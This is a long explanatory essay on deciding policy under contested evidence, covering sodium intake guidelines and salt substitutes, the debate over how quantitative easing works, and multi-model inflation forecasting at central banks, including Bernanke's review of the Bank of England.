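The US National Academies convened two expert panels on sodium within six years. The first, under the Academies' Institute of Medicine, agreed in *Sodium Intake in Populations* (2013) that high intake raises cardiovascular risk, but it found the evidence too inconsistent to say whether eating less than 2.3 grams a day raises or lowers that risk in the general population. The second, in *Dietary Reference Intakes for Sodium and Potassium* (2019), advised everyone aged 14 or over who eats more than 2.3 grams a day to cut down.

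Neither panel claimed to know that going below 2.3 grams is beneficial, although newspapers treated their conclusions as opposing verdicts. The panels differed mainly in what they counted as evidence. The sponsors of the 2013 study had asked for a review of disease and death, so that panel could not use blood pressure as a substitute and had to rely on observational studies that contradict one another. The 2019 panel used trials of blood pressure and the long follow-up of the Trials of Hypertension Prevention, and gave little weight to observational studies that measured sodium poorly.

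Scientists outside the panels were also reading different evidence. In *Why do we think we know what we know?* (2016), Trinquart, Johns and Galea collected 269 papers on whether cutting salt benefits populations. They classed 54% as supporting the idea, 33% as contradicting it and 13% as inconclusive. Authors were about 50% more likely to cite a paper that agreed with them than one that did not. Systematic reviews are supposed to find all the relevant studies, but when one review included a study, the chance that another review also included it was only 27%. The evidence officials receive may therefore depend on whom they ask.

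### How strong should the advice be?

WHO made its sodium limit a "strong" recommendation in 2012. Its reviewers had high certainty that eating less sodium lowers blood pressure, but much lower certainty about strokes and heart disease. The recommendation therefore looks well or poorly supported depending on which outcome is used to judge it.

WHO often issues strong advice on weak evidence. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence in effect estimates* (Alexander et al., 2014) covers 456 recommendations from WHO guidelines that used the GRADE system between 2007 and 2012. WHO panels had labelled 289 of them strong, and 160 of those (55%) rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. GRADE allows this in exceptional cases, but at WHO it had become the usual practice. The label matters because health ministries can adopt a strong recommendation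 without much further debate, but are expected to weigh local costs and values before adopting a conditional one.

### Targets for the food industry

In 2013 WHO's member states adopted a target of cutting average salt intake by 30% by 2025. Ten years later WHO reported that the world was far from on track to meet it.

Britain had started earlier, with a government salt programme that began in 2003 and set voluntary limits for dozens of types of processed food, tightening them every few years. Most salt in a Western diet is already in the food when people buy it, so changing recipes lowers intake even among people who ignore advice. If companies lower salt slowly and together, customers get used to the taste and have no saltier product to switch to. Average salt intake in England, measured from full-day urine, fell from 9.5 grams a day in the early 2000s to 8.1 grams in 2011. Deaths from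 stroke fell by about 40% over roughly the same period, but smoking also fell and treatment improved, so nobody can say how much of the decline was due to salt. Intake then stopped falling and was about 8.4 grams in 2018–19.

French bakers have made similar changes more recently. By 2023 most bread in France met new salt limits, which cut daily salt intake by about 350 milligrams, according to HealthDay's *Cutting salt in prepared foods can protect nations' heart health*. Researchers estimated that this prevents 1,186 heart-related deaths a year. Such estimates usually assume how strongly salt affects disease, so they cannot help settle how strong the effect is. One of the researchers said approvingly that the public had not noticed the change. Those who think low sodium is risky might object, since people cannot refuse a change they do not know about.

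The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most packaged food, issued voluntary targets in October 2021 to cut average sodium intake from 3.4 grams a day to 3 grams by April 2024, according to its progress summary. In August 2024 it proposed further targets for 163 types of food, aiming for an average of 2.75 grams, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA Issues “Phase II” Draft Guidance on Voluntary Sodium Reduction Targets* (2024). An average of 3 grams is at the bottom of the range that O'Donnell and colleagues found safest, and 2.75 is below it, so the FDA has in effect adopted the straight-line view. Both targets are still well above the Guidelines' 2.3 grams.

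The later targets are still a draft, and companies would have three years to meet them after the FDA makes them final. The agency has promised a report on the 2021 targets by the end of 2026. Its preliminary figures, weighted by sales, showed sodium falling in 52% of food categories and rising in 34%. The FDA called this encouraging. In *Little evidence of sodium reduction in food supply*, the Center for Science in the Public Interest analysed the agency's data and argued that there was little overall change.

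In July 2026 researchers at Johns Hopkins University presented a study of products launched between 2015 and 2025. Across nine categories that supply much of the country's sodium, they found practically no difference in sodium between products launched before and after the FDA set its targets, according to ConsultantLive's *FDA-Issued Sodium Targets Ineffective in Reducing Dietary Salt Intake*. The study covered only new products, so it would miss salt reductions in existing ones. Even so, the dispute over whether 2.75 grams is safe has had little practical importance so far, because American food has hardly moved towards that level.

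### Replacing salt instead of removing it

Salt substitutes replace some of the sodium chloride in ordinary salt with potassium chloride, which tastes similar. Potassium lowers blood pressure, so a substitute can help even if sodium falls only a little.

The Salt Substitute and Stroke Study (SSaSS) tested a salt substitute on 20,995 people in 600 villages in rural China. Most had already had a stroke, and the rest were 60 or older with high blood pressure. Neal, Wu and colleagues reported the results in *Effect of Salt Substitution on Cardiovascular Events and Death* (2021). The researchers randomly assigned half the villages to receive a substitute of 75% sodium chloride and 25% potassium chloride, while the other villages kept using ordinary salt. Over nearly five years, people given the substitute had 29.1 strokes per 1,000 people a year, compared with 33.7 for those using ordinary salt,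 a reduction of 14% (95% confidence interval 4% to 23%). Deaths were 12% lower with the substitute.

This is much stronger evidence than any observational study can offer, but it does not settle the argument about sodium. Daily sodium excretion fell by only about 0.35 grams, while potassium excretion rose by 0.8 grams. Ma and colleagues found that each extra gram of potassium was associated with an 18% lower risk. By their estimates, the extra potassium would lower risk by about 15% and the reduced sodium by about 6%, so potassium probably accounted for most of the benefit. The villagers also already ate very salty food, so few probably dropped into the disputed range. A government can therefore adopt substitutes without deciding who is right about the J-curve.

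Potassium-based salt substitutes carry a different danger, because the heart can stop if the kidneys fail to remove excess potassium from the blood. Neal and colleagues found no increase in serious cases of high potassium, but they had excluded people with known serious kidney disease and did not routinely test participants' blood. Partly for this reason, WHO recommended the substitutes only conditionally in January 2025 and left out people with kidney problems, children and pregnant women. Its advice is therefore weaker for a measure that prevented strokes in a large trial than for a sodium limit that no trial of that size has tested. This is defensible if the strength of a recommendation depends on possible harm as well as proof of benefit, but it is hard to explain to the public.

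The FDA is now letting manufacturers use salt substitutes more widely. Federal "standards of identity" set out what a product must contain to carry a name such as cheddar cheese, and many of them specified ordinary salt. A rule published in October 2026 permits substitutes under 139 of these standards (Crawford, 2026, *FDA eases salt-substitute rules amid MAHA push for healthier foods*). It takes effect on December 14, except for any dairy provisions that formal objections delay (GAO, *Use of Salt Substitutes To Reduce the Sodium Content in Standardized Foods*). The SSaSS researchers could exclude people with known kidney disease from their trial, but supermarkets can't screen shoppers, so American kidney patients will have to look for potassium chloride on the label.

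### The trial that nobody has run

In 2018 a group that included both supporters and critics of salt reduction proposed a trial in prisons to settle the argument. In *Can We End the Salt Wars With a Randomized Clinical Trial in a Prison Population?*, Jones, Luft and colleagues asked whether researchers could assign prisoners to diets with different amounts of salt and follow them for several years. Prison kitchens control most of what inmates eat, which would solve the problem that had weakened the counselling trials.

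No such trial has reported results. American rules restrict research on prisoners because people who depend on their jailers for everything may not feel free to refuse. Supporters reply that prisoners already have no say in how much salt is in their food. The trial would also have to be very large. Suppose that eating a gram less sodium a day lowers risk by as much as Ma and colleagues' figures imply, and that prisoners have events at the same rate as the participants in that research. A trial would then need about 1,150 events to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which means following some 42,000 people, more than a quarter of all federal prison inmates, for five years. If the true effect is the 5% that the blood-pressure trials suggest, it would need roughly ten times as many events. Looking for a J-curve would also require a third group on a very low-salt diet.

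Care homes raise fewer objections, and Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2023) ran a two-year trial in 48 of them in China. Residents whose kitchens used a potassium-based salt substitute had 40% fewer cardiovascular events. The researchers also gradually reduced the salt they supplied to some kitchens, but this had no significant effect on blood pressure.

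## Quantitative easing, a tool used before its workings were understood

When central banks began buying bonds on a huge scale in 2008 and 2009, they had less scientific agreement to rely on than the officials who set salt limits. Much of the economic theory of the time implied that the purchases would do almost nothing.

### Why central banks bought bonds

A central bank normally fights a recession by cutting its policy rate, but it can't cut far below zero, because savers can switch to cash. Quantitative easing (QE) targets long-term interest rates instead. The central bank creates reserves (deposits that commercial banks hold with it) and uses them to buy large quantities of bonds. If these purchases raise bond prices, they lower bond yields, the annual return to someone who buys at the current price.

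The Bank of Japan used the policy first, from 2001 to 2006, and targeted the quantity of reserves. In *Effects of the Quantitative Easing Policy* (2007), Hiroshi Ugai reviewed the research and found clear effects from the Bank's promise to keep rates at zero but mixed evidence that the extra reserves did much.

In November 2008 the Federal Reserve announced it would buy up to $600 billion of mortgage-backed securities and debt from the federal housing agencies. Three weeks later it cut its policy rate to between 0 and 0.25%, and in March 2009 it raised the planned total to $1.75 trillion and added Treasury bonds. Gagnon, Raskin and colleagues (2011), in *Large-Scale Asset Purchases by the Federal Reserve*, calculate that by March 2010 the Fed had bought the equivalent of 22% of all such long-term securities that existed when it started. They believe no investor had ever accumulated so many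 so quickly.

The Bank of England cut Bank Rate from 5% to 0.5% in five months and began buying assets in March 2009. By February 2010 it had spent £200 billion, about 14% of annual GDP, almost entirely on British government bonds, known as gilts.

### Why theory predicted little effect

In 1981 the economist Neil Wallace showed that, under certain conditions, a central bank changes nothing when it swaps one asset for another. Suppose it buys a risky long-term bond from a saver. The risk moves to the public accounts, but taxpayers, including the saver, cover any loss. If people foresee this, they demand the same return for bearing the same risk, so the bond's price doesn't change.

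Gauti Eggertsson and Michael Woodford extended the argument in 2003 to an economy with its policy rate at zero. In their model, bond purchases matter only if they change what people expect the central bank to do later. A promise to keep rates low would therefore have the same effect without any purchases.

These results depend on strong assumptions, including that investors care only about an asset's payoffs and can trade freely. In practice, pension funds want long-term bonds to match the pensions they owe, and few traders have enough money to even out every price difference. If these limits matter, purchases can move prices. Economists knew this in 2008 but disagreed about how large the limits were.

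In January 2014 an interviewer asked Ben Bernanke, who was about to step down as Fed chairman, whether he had been confident that QE would work. Bernanke replied that the problem with QE is that "it works in practice, but it doesn't work in ...". The transcript, the Brookings Institution's *Central Banking After the Great Recession* (2014), shows that he quickly qualified the joke. The Fed had Japan's experience to draw on, and Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz had long argued that swapping liquid assets for less liquid ones stimulates an economy. Saft objected in *You must be joking, Mr. Bernanke*, asking readers to imagine a NASA official making the same joke about booster rockets. The Fed, however, could not postpone the recession as NASA can postpone a launch.

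### Three ways to lower a long-term yield

The yield on a government bond has two parts:

long-term yield = average short-term rate expected over the bond's life + term premium

The term premium is the extra return investors want for tying up their money at a fixed rate when interest rates may rise. Economists measure changes in yields in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

If investors expect the policy rate to be zero for two years and 2.5% for the next eight, the average expected rate over the ten years is 2%. With a term premium of 1%, a ten-year bond yields 3%.

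QE might change the first part through signalling. Investors may read the purchases as a sign that the central bank will keep its policy rate low for longer. The purchases may also give the bank a reason to do so, because it will lose money on the bonds if it raises rates. If investors now expect three years at zero instead of two, the ten-year average falls to 1.75%, a drop of 25 basis points.

QE might change the second part through portfolio balance. When the central bank takes long-term bonds off the market, private investors have less interest-rate risk to carry and accept a smaller premium for it. They also put the money they received into other assets, such as corporate bonds and shares, which raises those prices too. If the premium on a ten-year bond falls by 40 basis points and the premium on shorter bonds falls in proportion to their length, the two channels have very different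 effects:

| Length of bond | Fall in yield from signalling | Fall in yield from portfolio balance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 83 basis points | 12 basis points |
| 5 years | 50 basis points | 20 basis points |
| 10 years | 25 basis points | 40 basis points |

Signalling has its largest effect on medium-term bonds, because an extra year of zero interest rates is a bigger share of their life. It should also move the prices of futures contracts, which traders use to bet on future short-term rates. Portfolio balance has its largest effect on long bonds, and the effect should last as long as the central bank holds the assets it bought.

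The third channel is market liquidity. In a panic, investors avoid bonds they may not be able to resell. A large, regular buyer reassures them, which lowers yields on the securities that had become hard to trade. This effect should fade when the buying stops. Gagnon and colleagues found signs of it early in the programmes, when unusually cheap older Treasury bonds returned to normal prices after the Fed bought them. Yields hardly moved as the programmes wound down, so the researchers concluded that the effect was no longer important by then.

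Krishnamurthy and Vissing-Jorgensen (2011), in *The Effects of Quantitative Easing on Interest Rates*, point out that QE can also raise Treasury yields relative to other yields by increasing liquidity. QE gives investors more reserves, which are even easier to spend than Treasury bonds, so investors may pay a smaller premium for the convenience of Treasuries.

### What happened on announcement days

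Bond traders react immediately to news of future purchases, so economists measured how yields changed around announcements. Gagnon and colleagues chose eight Fed communications between November 2008 and November 2009 and added up the one-day changes. The ten-year Treasury yield fell by a total of 91 basis points. It fell 47 basis points, more than half of the total, on March 18, 2009, when the Fed said it would buy Treasury bonds.

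Their own figures show how much the result depends on the choice of days:

| Days included | Ten-year Treasury yield | Estimated term premium | Yield on medium-grade corporate bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight chosen announcements | −91 | −71 | −67 |
| Those eight plus all other FOMC statements and minutes | −55 | −47 | −72 |
| Every day from November 24, 2008 to March 31, 2010 | +50 | +30 | −489 |

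The ten-year yield was higher at the end of the purchases than at the start. Gagnon and colleagues attribute this to other developments: the economy was recovering, forecasts of the federal deficit had more than doubled, and investors who had moved into Treasuries during the panic were returning to riskier assets. The large fall in corporate yields is consistent with that explanation, but it does not show that the 91-basis-point drop lasted, because no one can observe what yields would have been without QE.

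In *A Skeptical View of the Impact of the Fed's Balance Sheet* (2018), David Greenlaw, James Hamilton and colleagues examined a much broader set of days with Fed news than announcement studies do. They found that the Fed's actions were not a dominant influence on ten-year yields, and that the initial effects of announcements tended not to persist. Their method could miss a lasting effect, which is hard to detect among months of larger movements in yields. Announcement studies can also understate the effect. Investors expected the Fed's second programme, QE2, well before it was announced in November 2010, and much of its effect may therefore have come earlier.

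Joyce, Lasaosa and colleagues (2011), in *The Financial Market Impact of Quantitative Easing in the United Kingdom*, estimated that the Bank of England's purchases lowered medium- and long-term gilt yields by about 100 basis points. To separate the effects of signalling and scarcity, they compared gilt yields with rates on overnight index swaps, contracts that exchange a fixed rate for the actual overnight rate. Swap rates reflect expected short-term rates, and the Bank was not buying swaps. Signalling should therefore lower gilt yields and swap rates together, whereas making gilts scarce should lower gilt yields further. Gilt yields fell much further than swap rates, so Joyce and colleagues concluded that portfolio balance, the scarcity channel, accounted for most of the effect.

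Gagnon and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion for the United States, where their model assigned 71 of the 91 basis points to the term premium. Bauer and Rudebusch disputed this in *The Signaling Channel for Federal Reserve Bond Purchases* (2013). Standard models assume that short-term rates return to normal faster than they do, so their long-range forecasts barely move when investors revise their expectations of Fed policy, and the models attribute the remaining change in yields to the term premium. Using futures prices instead, Bauer and Rudebusch found that lower expected policy rates could explain 54% of the fall in three-year yields. In the United States, unlike in Britain, swap rates fell about as much as Treasury yields.

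That comparison does not settle the American case, because Treasuries and swaps are close substitutes there, and a fall in the premium on one could spread to the other and look like signalling. When Bauer and Rudebusch calculated margins of error for the usual type of model, they could not rule out that the whole effect came from the term premium, or that all of it came from expected rates. They got more precise estimates, with a larger role for signalling, only by adding restrictions to the model.

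In *The Term-Premium Effect of the Federal Reserve's Asset Purchase Announcements*, D'Amico, Li and colleagues (2014) used intraday price changes in individual bonds to show that both the scarcity of particular bonds and the reduction in overall interest-rate risk moved prices. Yields fell by about 8 basis points for each $100 billion of unexpected purchases.

Which channel quantitative easing works through has practical consequences. Krishnamurthy and Vissing-Jorgensen compared the Fed's first programme, which included $1.25 trillion of mortgage-backed securities, with QE2, which bought only Treasuries. Mortgage rates fell substantially under the first programme. QE2 lowered Treasury yields but had smaller effects on mortgage and corporate rates, which fell mainly because investors expected a lower policy rate. Krishnamurthy and Vissing-Jorgensen therefore asked whether the Fed could have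 achieved most of QE2's effect by promising low rates, without risking losses on bonds.

### Who measures the effect on the economy

Central banks sought lower yields to increase spending and jobs and, with prices threatening to fall, to raise inflation somewhat. These effects take longer to appear than the fall in yields and are harder to isolate, and much of the research on them comes from the institutions that made the purchases. The Bank of England's own early review, *The United Kingdom's quantitative easing policy* by Joyce, Tong and Woods, judged the effects economically significant but their size considerably uncertain.

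*Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 54 studies of QE's effects on output or prices in the United States, Britain and the euro area. On average, purchases worth 1% of GDP raised output by 0.24% at the peak and prices by 0.19%. A few studies reported very large effects on output, which pulled the mean above the median of 0.16%. For a programme worth 14% of GDP, the mean implies a 3.4% rise in output and the median 2.2%.

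All the papers with central bank authors found a statistically significant effect on output, compared with half of those by academics alone. The estimated peak effect of a 1%-of-GDP programme was 0.15 percentage points higher in papers with only central bank authors than in papers with none, a difference of about two-thirds of the average estimate. Central bank researchers who reported larger effects on output also went on to better jobs. An estimate one standard deviation higher was associated with a rise of about half a step on a six-step career ladder. In a survey of 24 central banks, 38% said that managers always reviewed research papers before release.

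This does not prove that researchers bent their results. People who believe monetary policy works may choose to work at central banks, and academics have their own incentive to publish striking findings. The German Bundesbank, whose leaders opposed QE, offers a partial check. Papers with Bundesbank authors found smaller effects on output than academic papers did. This fits the idea that managers' views affect results, but the statistical evidence is weak.

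Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, reanalysed the data with methods that give less weight to extreme estimates. The gap in effect sizes shrank and in most versions was no longer statistically significant, but the findings on careers and on the more positive language of central bank papers remained. Both had worked at the Bank of England, and their research is in the sample. The original team, Fabo and colleagues, replied in *Fifty Shades of QE: Robust Evidence* that most of the extreme estimates came from influential papers in respected journals and deserved full weight. But publication in a good journal does not make an estimate right, and a gap that depends on a handful of papers is weak evidence about central bank researchers in general. Central bank and academic papers both find on average that QE raised output, so the two groups agree more than the dispute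 suggests.

### Losses and the difficulty of reversing

In his 2014 interview Bernanke called possible losses on the bonds "perhaps a public relations risk", noting that the Fed had already paid the Treasury hundreds of billions of dollars. At the time the Fed was earning more on its bonds than it paid on reserves. A central bank that holds $1 trillion of bonds paying 2%, and pays 0.25% on the reserves it created to buy them, earns $17.5 billion a year. If it raises the rate on reserves to 5% to fight inflation, it loses $30 billion a year.

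This happened after 2022, and the Fed lost about $114 billion in 2023 and $78 billion in 2024. It can keep operating at a loss, but it stopped most of its payments to the US Treasury and must make up the shortfall from later profits before it resumes them. The British Treasury had agreed at the outset to cover any losses. It received about £124 billion in profits up to 2022 and has since paid tens of billions back. Bernanke was right that these sums are not the whole cost or benefit, because a stronger economy also brings in taxes. But taxpayers bear the losses, and neither country's legislature voted on each round of purchases.

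Starting in 2022, the Fed raised its policy rate by more than five percentage points in sixteen months, even though higher rates meant losses on its bonds. This is evidence against the signalling theory that fear of such losses commits a central bank to low rates.

In July 2021, before the losses began, the Economic Affairs Committee of the House of Lords published *Quantitative easing: a dangerous addiction?* Its members included Mervyn King, who had been governor of the Bank of England when QE began. The committee accepted that QE had calmed financial markets but found limited evidence that it had raised growth. It asked the Bank to explain in more detail how QE affects the economy and how the Bank would reverse it. It also noted that no central bank had yet successfully reversed QE over the medium to long term.

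The Fed has since partly reversed its quantitative easing. Its holdings rose from under $1 trillion before the financial crisis to about $9 trillion in 2022 and have fallen to about $6.8 trillion, mostly because it let bonds mature without replacing them, according to Reuters' *Fed's policy committee to weigh balance sheet issues early next year* (2026). It has found that it can't go much lower without unsettling the markets for overnight loans. Banks now rely on large reserves, partly because regulators require them to keep emergency cash. Letting bonds mature reduces those reserves, and if they become scarce, banks bid up overnight rates. That happened in September 2019, and Campbell (2026), in *To shrink the balance sheet, Fed must move past 2019 fears*, treats avoiding a repeat as the main constraint on further reductions. Reuters' *Fed's Warsh flags new tasks forces to study Fed operations*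 (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Fed was buying short-term Treasury bills to keep reserves ample.

Kevin Warsh, the current chairman, argues that the large holdings distort markets and draw the Fed into decisions that belong to elected officials. Others at the Fed reply that the present system controls short-term rates well and that the holdings do not distort markets. Warsh has given the question to a task force led by the economists Karen Dynan, Raghuram Rajan and Jeremy Stein, one of five reviewing the Fed's work. Its remit, set out in the Federal Reserve's *Balance Sheet Policy* (2026), covers the benefits and risks of ample reserves, the mix of assets the Fed holds and alternative ways of running monetary policy. Warsh expects its recommendations to reach the FOMC early in 2027. Academics and industry analysts think looser rules on emergency cash will be key to any large reduction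 in the holdings, according to Campbell's *As the Fed rethinks its balance sheet, all eyes are on liabilities* (2026).

### Whether acting was justified

Bernanke argued for acting because the policy rate had reached zero and the economy still needed more support. Unemployment was heading for 10%, and waiting for economists to agree on a mechanism would have meant waiting indefinitely, since they still disagree. The Fed could also see within a day whether yields had fallen, and could stop buying if they had not.

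Critics answer that the Fed acted first and found its reasons later. The blog post *Ben Bernanke and the Term Structure of Interest Rates* (2013) describes the Fed's supporting research as partly reverse engineering, because QE came before the work that rationalised it. A former economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, writing for the Cato Institute, calls the theoretical foundations shaky and the evidence no more convincing. The quick feedback was also incomplete, because a fall in yields on the day of an announcement does not show how long the effect will last, how much employment will rise or what reversing the policy will cost.

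The case for the first purchases is stronger than the case for QE2. Markets were close to collapse, the purchases helped to restore trading, and almost any plausible mechanism supported buying. By QE2 the panic was over, and the mechanism had become important to the decision. If purchases worked by making particular assets scarce, the Fed should have bought more mortgage securities. If they worked mainly through signalling, it could have first tried a firmer promise about future interest rates, which would have exposed it to smaller losses on bonds.

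## Forecasting with several rival models at central banks

Because interest rates affect inflation only after a long delay, a committee that waits for inflation to move will act too late. Central banks therefore set rates based on forecasts. But economists disagree about how to model the economy, just as they did about how QE works, so most central banks run several models that contradict one another and rely on people to decide between them.

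### One forecast round

Every quarter the Bank of England publishes forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment for the next three years. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, former Fed chairman Ben Bernanke (2024) describes the round that ended in November 2023, part of which he watched from inside. The round began five to six weeks before the policy meeting, when the Office for National Statistics released new national accounts. Staff started from the previous quarter's forecast and updated it.

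Bank of England staff first forecast the current quarter and the next one, using early data, statistical models and judgment. For inflation, they forecast the prices of individual goods and services and combined them. The forecast for later quarters had to start from these near-term figures. Staff used the Bank's main model, COMPASS, as a framework for this longer forecast, fed in results from other models and adjusted the outcome by judgment.

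Three to four weeks before the meeting, staff presented a provisional forecast to the nine members of the MPC, who added their own judgments. For example, members had concluded that high inflation was pushing up wages by more, and for longer, than the models implied, so they changed the forecasts for inflation and wages. Such adjustments usually carry over from one round to the next. After several more meetings, the MPC approved the forecast and voted on the policy rate. It published the forecast and the rate decision the next day.

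By convention, the published forecast assumed that interest rates would follow the path implied by market prices and that the government would keep to its announced tax and spending plans, so it could differ from what the committee expected to happen. The February 2021 forecast therefore left out a widely expected renewal of the furlough scheme, which subsidised the wages of workers idled by the pandemic. The government announced the renewal shortly afterwards, and unemployment was lower than the Bank had forecast.

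At the Fed, staff write the forecast with little or no input from policymakers and keep it confidential for five years. FOMC members publish their individual projections instead.

### What the models assume

COMPASS is a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. It builds the economy from households and firms that plan ahead, make the best choices open to them and have "rational" expectations, meaning they make no systematic mistakes about the future. Wages and prices adjust slowly, since otherwise interest rates would have no effect on output or jobs in the model. Long-run inflation expectations are fixed at the 2% target. The model is fairly small, with 18 observed variables, and it had no detailed treatment of banks or energy when Bernanke reviewed it.

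The Fed's main model, FRB/US, is semi-structural. Its equations describe the main sectors of the economy, but the modellers link them more loosely and can choose patterns of expectations that fit the data. They don't have to derive every equation from the choices of an ideal household or firm. As a result, they have less theory to guide them when they predict how people would respond to an untried policy.

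Statistical models use little or no economic theory. An autoregression predicts inflation from its own past values, and a vector autoregression predicts several variables from the past values of all of them. These models are a useful check on assumptions about behaviour, but they can only project patterns already in the data. Central banks also keep sector models, which cover housing, energy or finance in more detail.

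### Where the models contradict one another

Rival models can give different forecasts of how quickly high inflation will fall. Suppose inflation is 6% and the target is 2%. A model that assumes everyone trusts the target might predict 3% in a year. An autoregression estimated on a period when 70% of the gap between inflation and the target remained after each year would predict 4.8%. A committee might leave interest rates alone based on the first forecast but raise them based on the second. Bernanke reports that COMPASS forecasts tended to return inflation to 2% too quickly.

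The models also differ on how interest rates affect the economy. COMPASS could not fully capture some of the ways this happens. The Bank organised its forecast around COMPASS, but by 2023 staff had stopped using it to predict the effects of rate changes. For that they used a separate model that traces how households, companies and banks respond.

The models also differ in how they treat wages. Some emphasise how higher wages raise prices. In a model that Bernanke built with the economist Olivier Blanchard, higher prices also raise wages, so a temporary jump in energy costs can keep inflation high after energy prices have stopped rising. Choosing a policy rate that works tolerably well in all these models is a separate problem from forecasting with them.

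### Why combining forecasts helps

Two flawed forecasts can produce a better one if their errors partly cancel out. J. M. Bates and Clive Granger set out the arithmetic in *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969). Suppose that neither forecast is systematically too high or too low. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of their errors, which measure the size of a typical miss, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors. If a forecaster gives the first forecast a weight of *w* and the second a weight of 1 − *w*, the error variance of the combination is:

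*w*²σ₁² + (1 − *w*)²σ₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρσ₁σ₂

Suppose model A typically misses inflation by 1 percentage point and model B by 2 points, and their errors are unrelated. If a combined forecast puts 80% of the weight on A and 20% on B, the variance of its error is 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.80. Its typical error is the square root of that, or 0.89 points, which is 11% smaller than A's even though B is half as accurate as A.

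The weight on A that minimises the variance is:

*w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

With unrelated errors, this gives the 80% used above. If the correlation is 0.5, the last term of the variance formula adds 0.32 and the same mixture has a variance of 1.12, which is higher than the variance of A alone. The best weight on A is now 100%, because model B no longer improves the forecast even though it is as accurate as before.

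Averaging two equally good forecasts helps little if their errors are highly correlated. It cuts the typical error by 29% if the errors are unrelated, 13% if their correlation is 0.5 and less than 1% if it is 0.97. If the errors of every pair of models have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average can never fall below half that of a single model, however many models the bank runs. For example, ten models that all assume people trust the inflation target will go wrong together when people stop trusting it.

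The formula also needs error variances and correlations, which forecasters must estimate from a short and changing record. This is one reason simple averages often do as well as calculated weights. At the Bank of England, staff and the MPC combine models largely by judgment. Judgment can account for events that aren't in any model's data, but it makes it harder to tell afterwards which model or person was responsible for an error.

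### What Bernanke found

The Bank of England's governing board, the Court, announced in July 2023 that Bernanke would review the Bank's forecasting (Bank of England, 2024). The Bank's forecasts had repeatedly missed the surge in inflation that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine (City AM, *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform after Bernanke*). Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* suggests that the Bank at first treated the surge as temporary because it was too confident that people would keep expecting low inflation. The Bank's COMPASS model had that assumption built in.

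Bernanke's team held about 60 interviews and compared the Bank with six other central banks. The table gives the root mean squared error of inflation forecasts made one year ahead, in percentage points. This is a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors. The Fed is missing from the table because it publishes forecasts on a different schedule.

| Forecaster | 2015–19 | Mid-2021 to autumn 2023 |
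|---|---|---|
| Bank of Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |
| Norges Bank (Norway) | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 |
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Riksbank (Sweden) | 0.38 | 5.01 |
| Average of outside forecasters of UK inflation | 0.62 | 4.67 |

Bernanke saw little reason to single out the Bank of England for criticism. Its growth forecasts were the worst of five central banks in the first year of the pandemic, but British output also swung unusually widely.

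The Bank's errors in forecasting inflation one year ahead had a correlation of 0.97 with outside forecasters' errors, so averaging the two forecasts would have improved accuracy by almost nothing. The correlation could mean that the same unforeseeable shocks hit everyone, or that everyone shared the same mistaken assumptions. Bernanke mostly blamed the shocks, and thought any failures of method were common to central banks in general. Comparing forecasters who think alike cannot show how much better a different approach would have done.

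The review was much harsher about how the Bank produced its forecasts. Key software was out of date, and staff often moved results from one model to another by hand. Years of makeshift fixes had made the system so unwieldy that staff had little time to test models, re-estimate them or try alternatives. Promotion usually meant changing jobs, and surveyed staff had spent an average of only about three years in their current role.

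Bernanke also criticised the habit of starting each forecast from the last one. Small adjustments are usually sensible, but they can make forecasters slower to notice that the economy has changed. Repeatedly adjusting a model's output by judgment can hide the same problem. If staff add half a point to a model's wage forecast every quarter, the published figure may look reasonable while the model remains wrong about wages.

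Bernanke made 12 recommendations. On infrastructure, he advised the Bank to modernise its data systems, assign more staff to maintaining models, and replace or overhaul COMPASS. The new framework should not assume that people always trust the inflation target, and it should allow wages and prices to affect each other. To improve decisions, staff should identify large errors and their causes, and meet MPC members regularly to consider whether a model or judgment needs more than a small change. Bernanke also wanted the Bank to examine alternative scenarios and drop its fan charts, which show the range of possible outcomes, but advised it to repair the infrastructure first.

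### What outside economists thought was missing

Aikman and Barwell's *The Bernanke Review* collects 28 responses, many from former Bank staff and MPC members. Several contributors regretted that Bernanke had not proposed giving the staff responsibility for the forecast. DeAnne Julius, a founding member of the MPC, argued that this would free members to gather outside evidence instead of negotiating over technical details. Jack Meaning of Barclays pointed out that members vote individually but had to agree on a joint forecast, which produced one that "no single MPC member believes in".

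Michael Grady, who had produced the Bank's forecast for several years, thought a forecast agreed by the whole committee was a stronger basis for policy. But he also wanted staff to begin with their own preferred forecast, undo old judgments where necessary and present alternatives with probabilities. The MPC would then decide how to weight them, which would make explicit how the forecasts were combined.

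If staff owned the forecast, it would be easier to see who had made which judgment, but the forecast would not necessarily be more accurate. The European Central Bank's staff own its forecast, and their inflation errors during the surge were larger than the Bank of England's.

The econometricians David Hendry and John Muellbauer objected to DSGE models altogether. They argued that the mathematics used to derive these models is valid only if the average levels of variables do not shift. They also criticised models that pull their forecasts back towards a fixed long-run average, because such models keep doing so after the average has shifted. Their example was Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, whose productivity forecasts were seriously wrong for a decade. A method that adapted to the shift would have cut its errors by 75% in the decade after early 2010. They faulted the review for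 not stressing the need to test whether a model's equations still hold when policy changes.

David Aikman, a former Bank economist, preferred semi-structural models because staff can add a new force without first deriving it from individual behaviour. He noted that the Fed had refined FRB/US for about 30 years while the Bank had replaced its main model. Richard Barwell agreed that such models explain the data better, but warned that policymakers would have to do more themselves to keep the whole story consistent.

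Comparing central banks does not settle this argument. Canada, which uses a semi-structural model, had the smallest errors during the surge. But Norway and New Zealand use DSGE models, and both forecast inflation more accurately than the Bank of England. The countries also faced different shocks. Julius doubted that any better model estimated on past data would have predicted the effects of a pandemic or a war.

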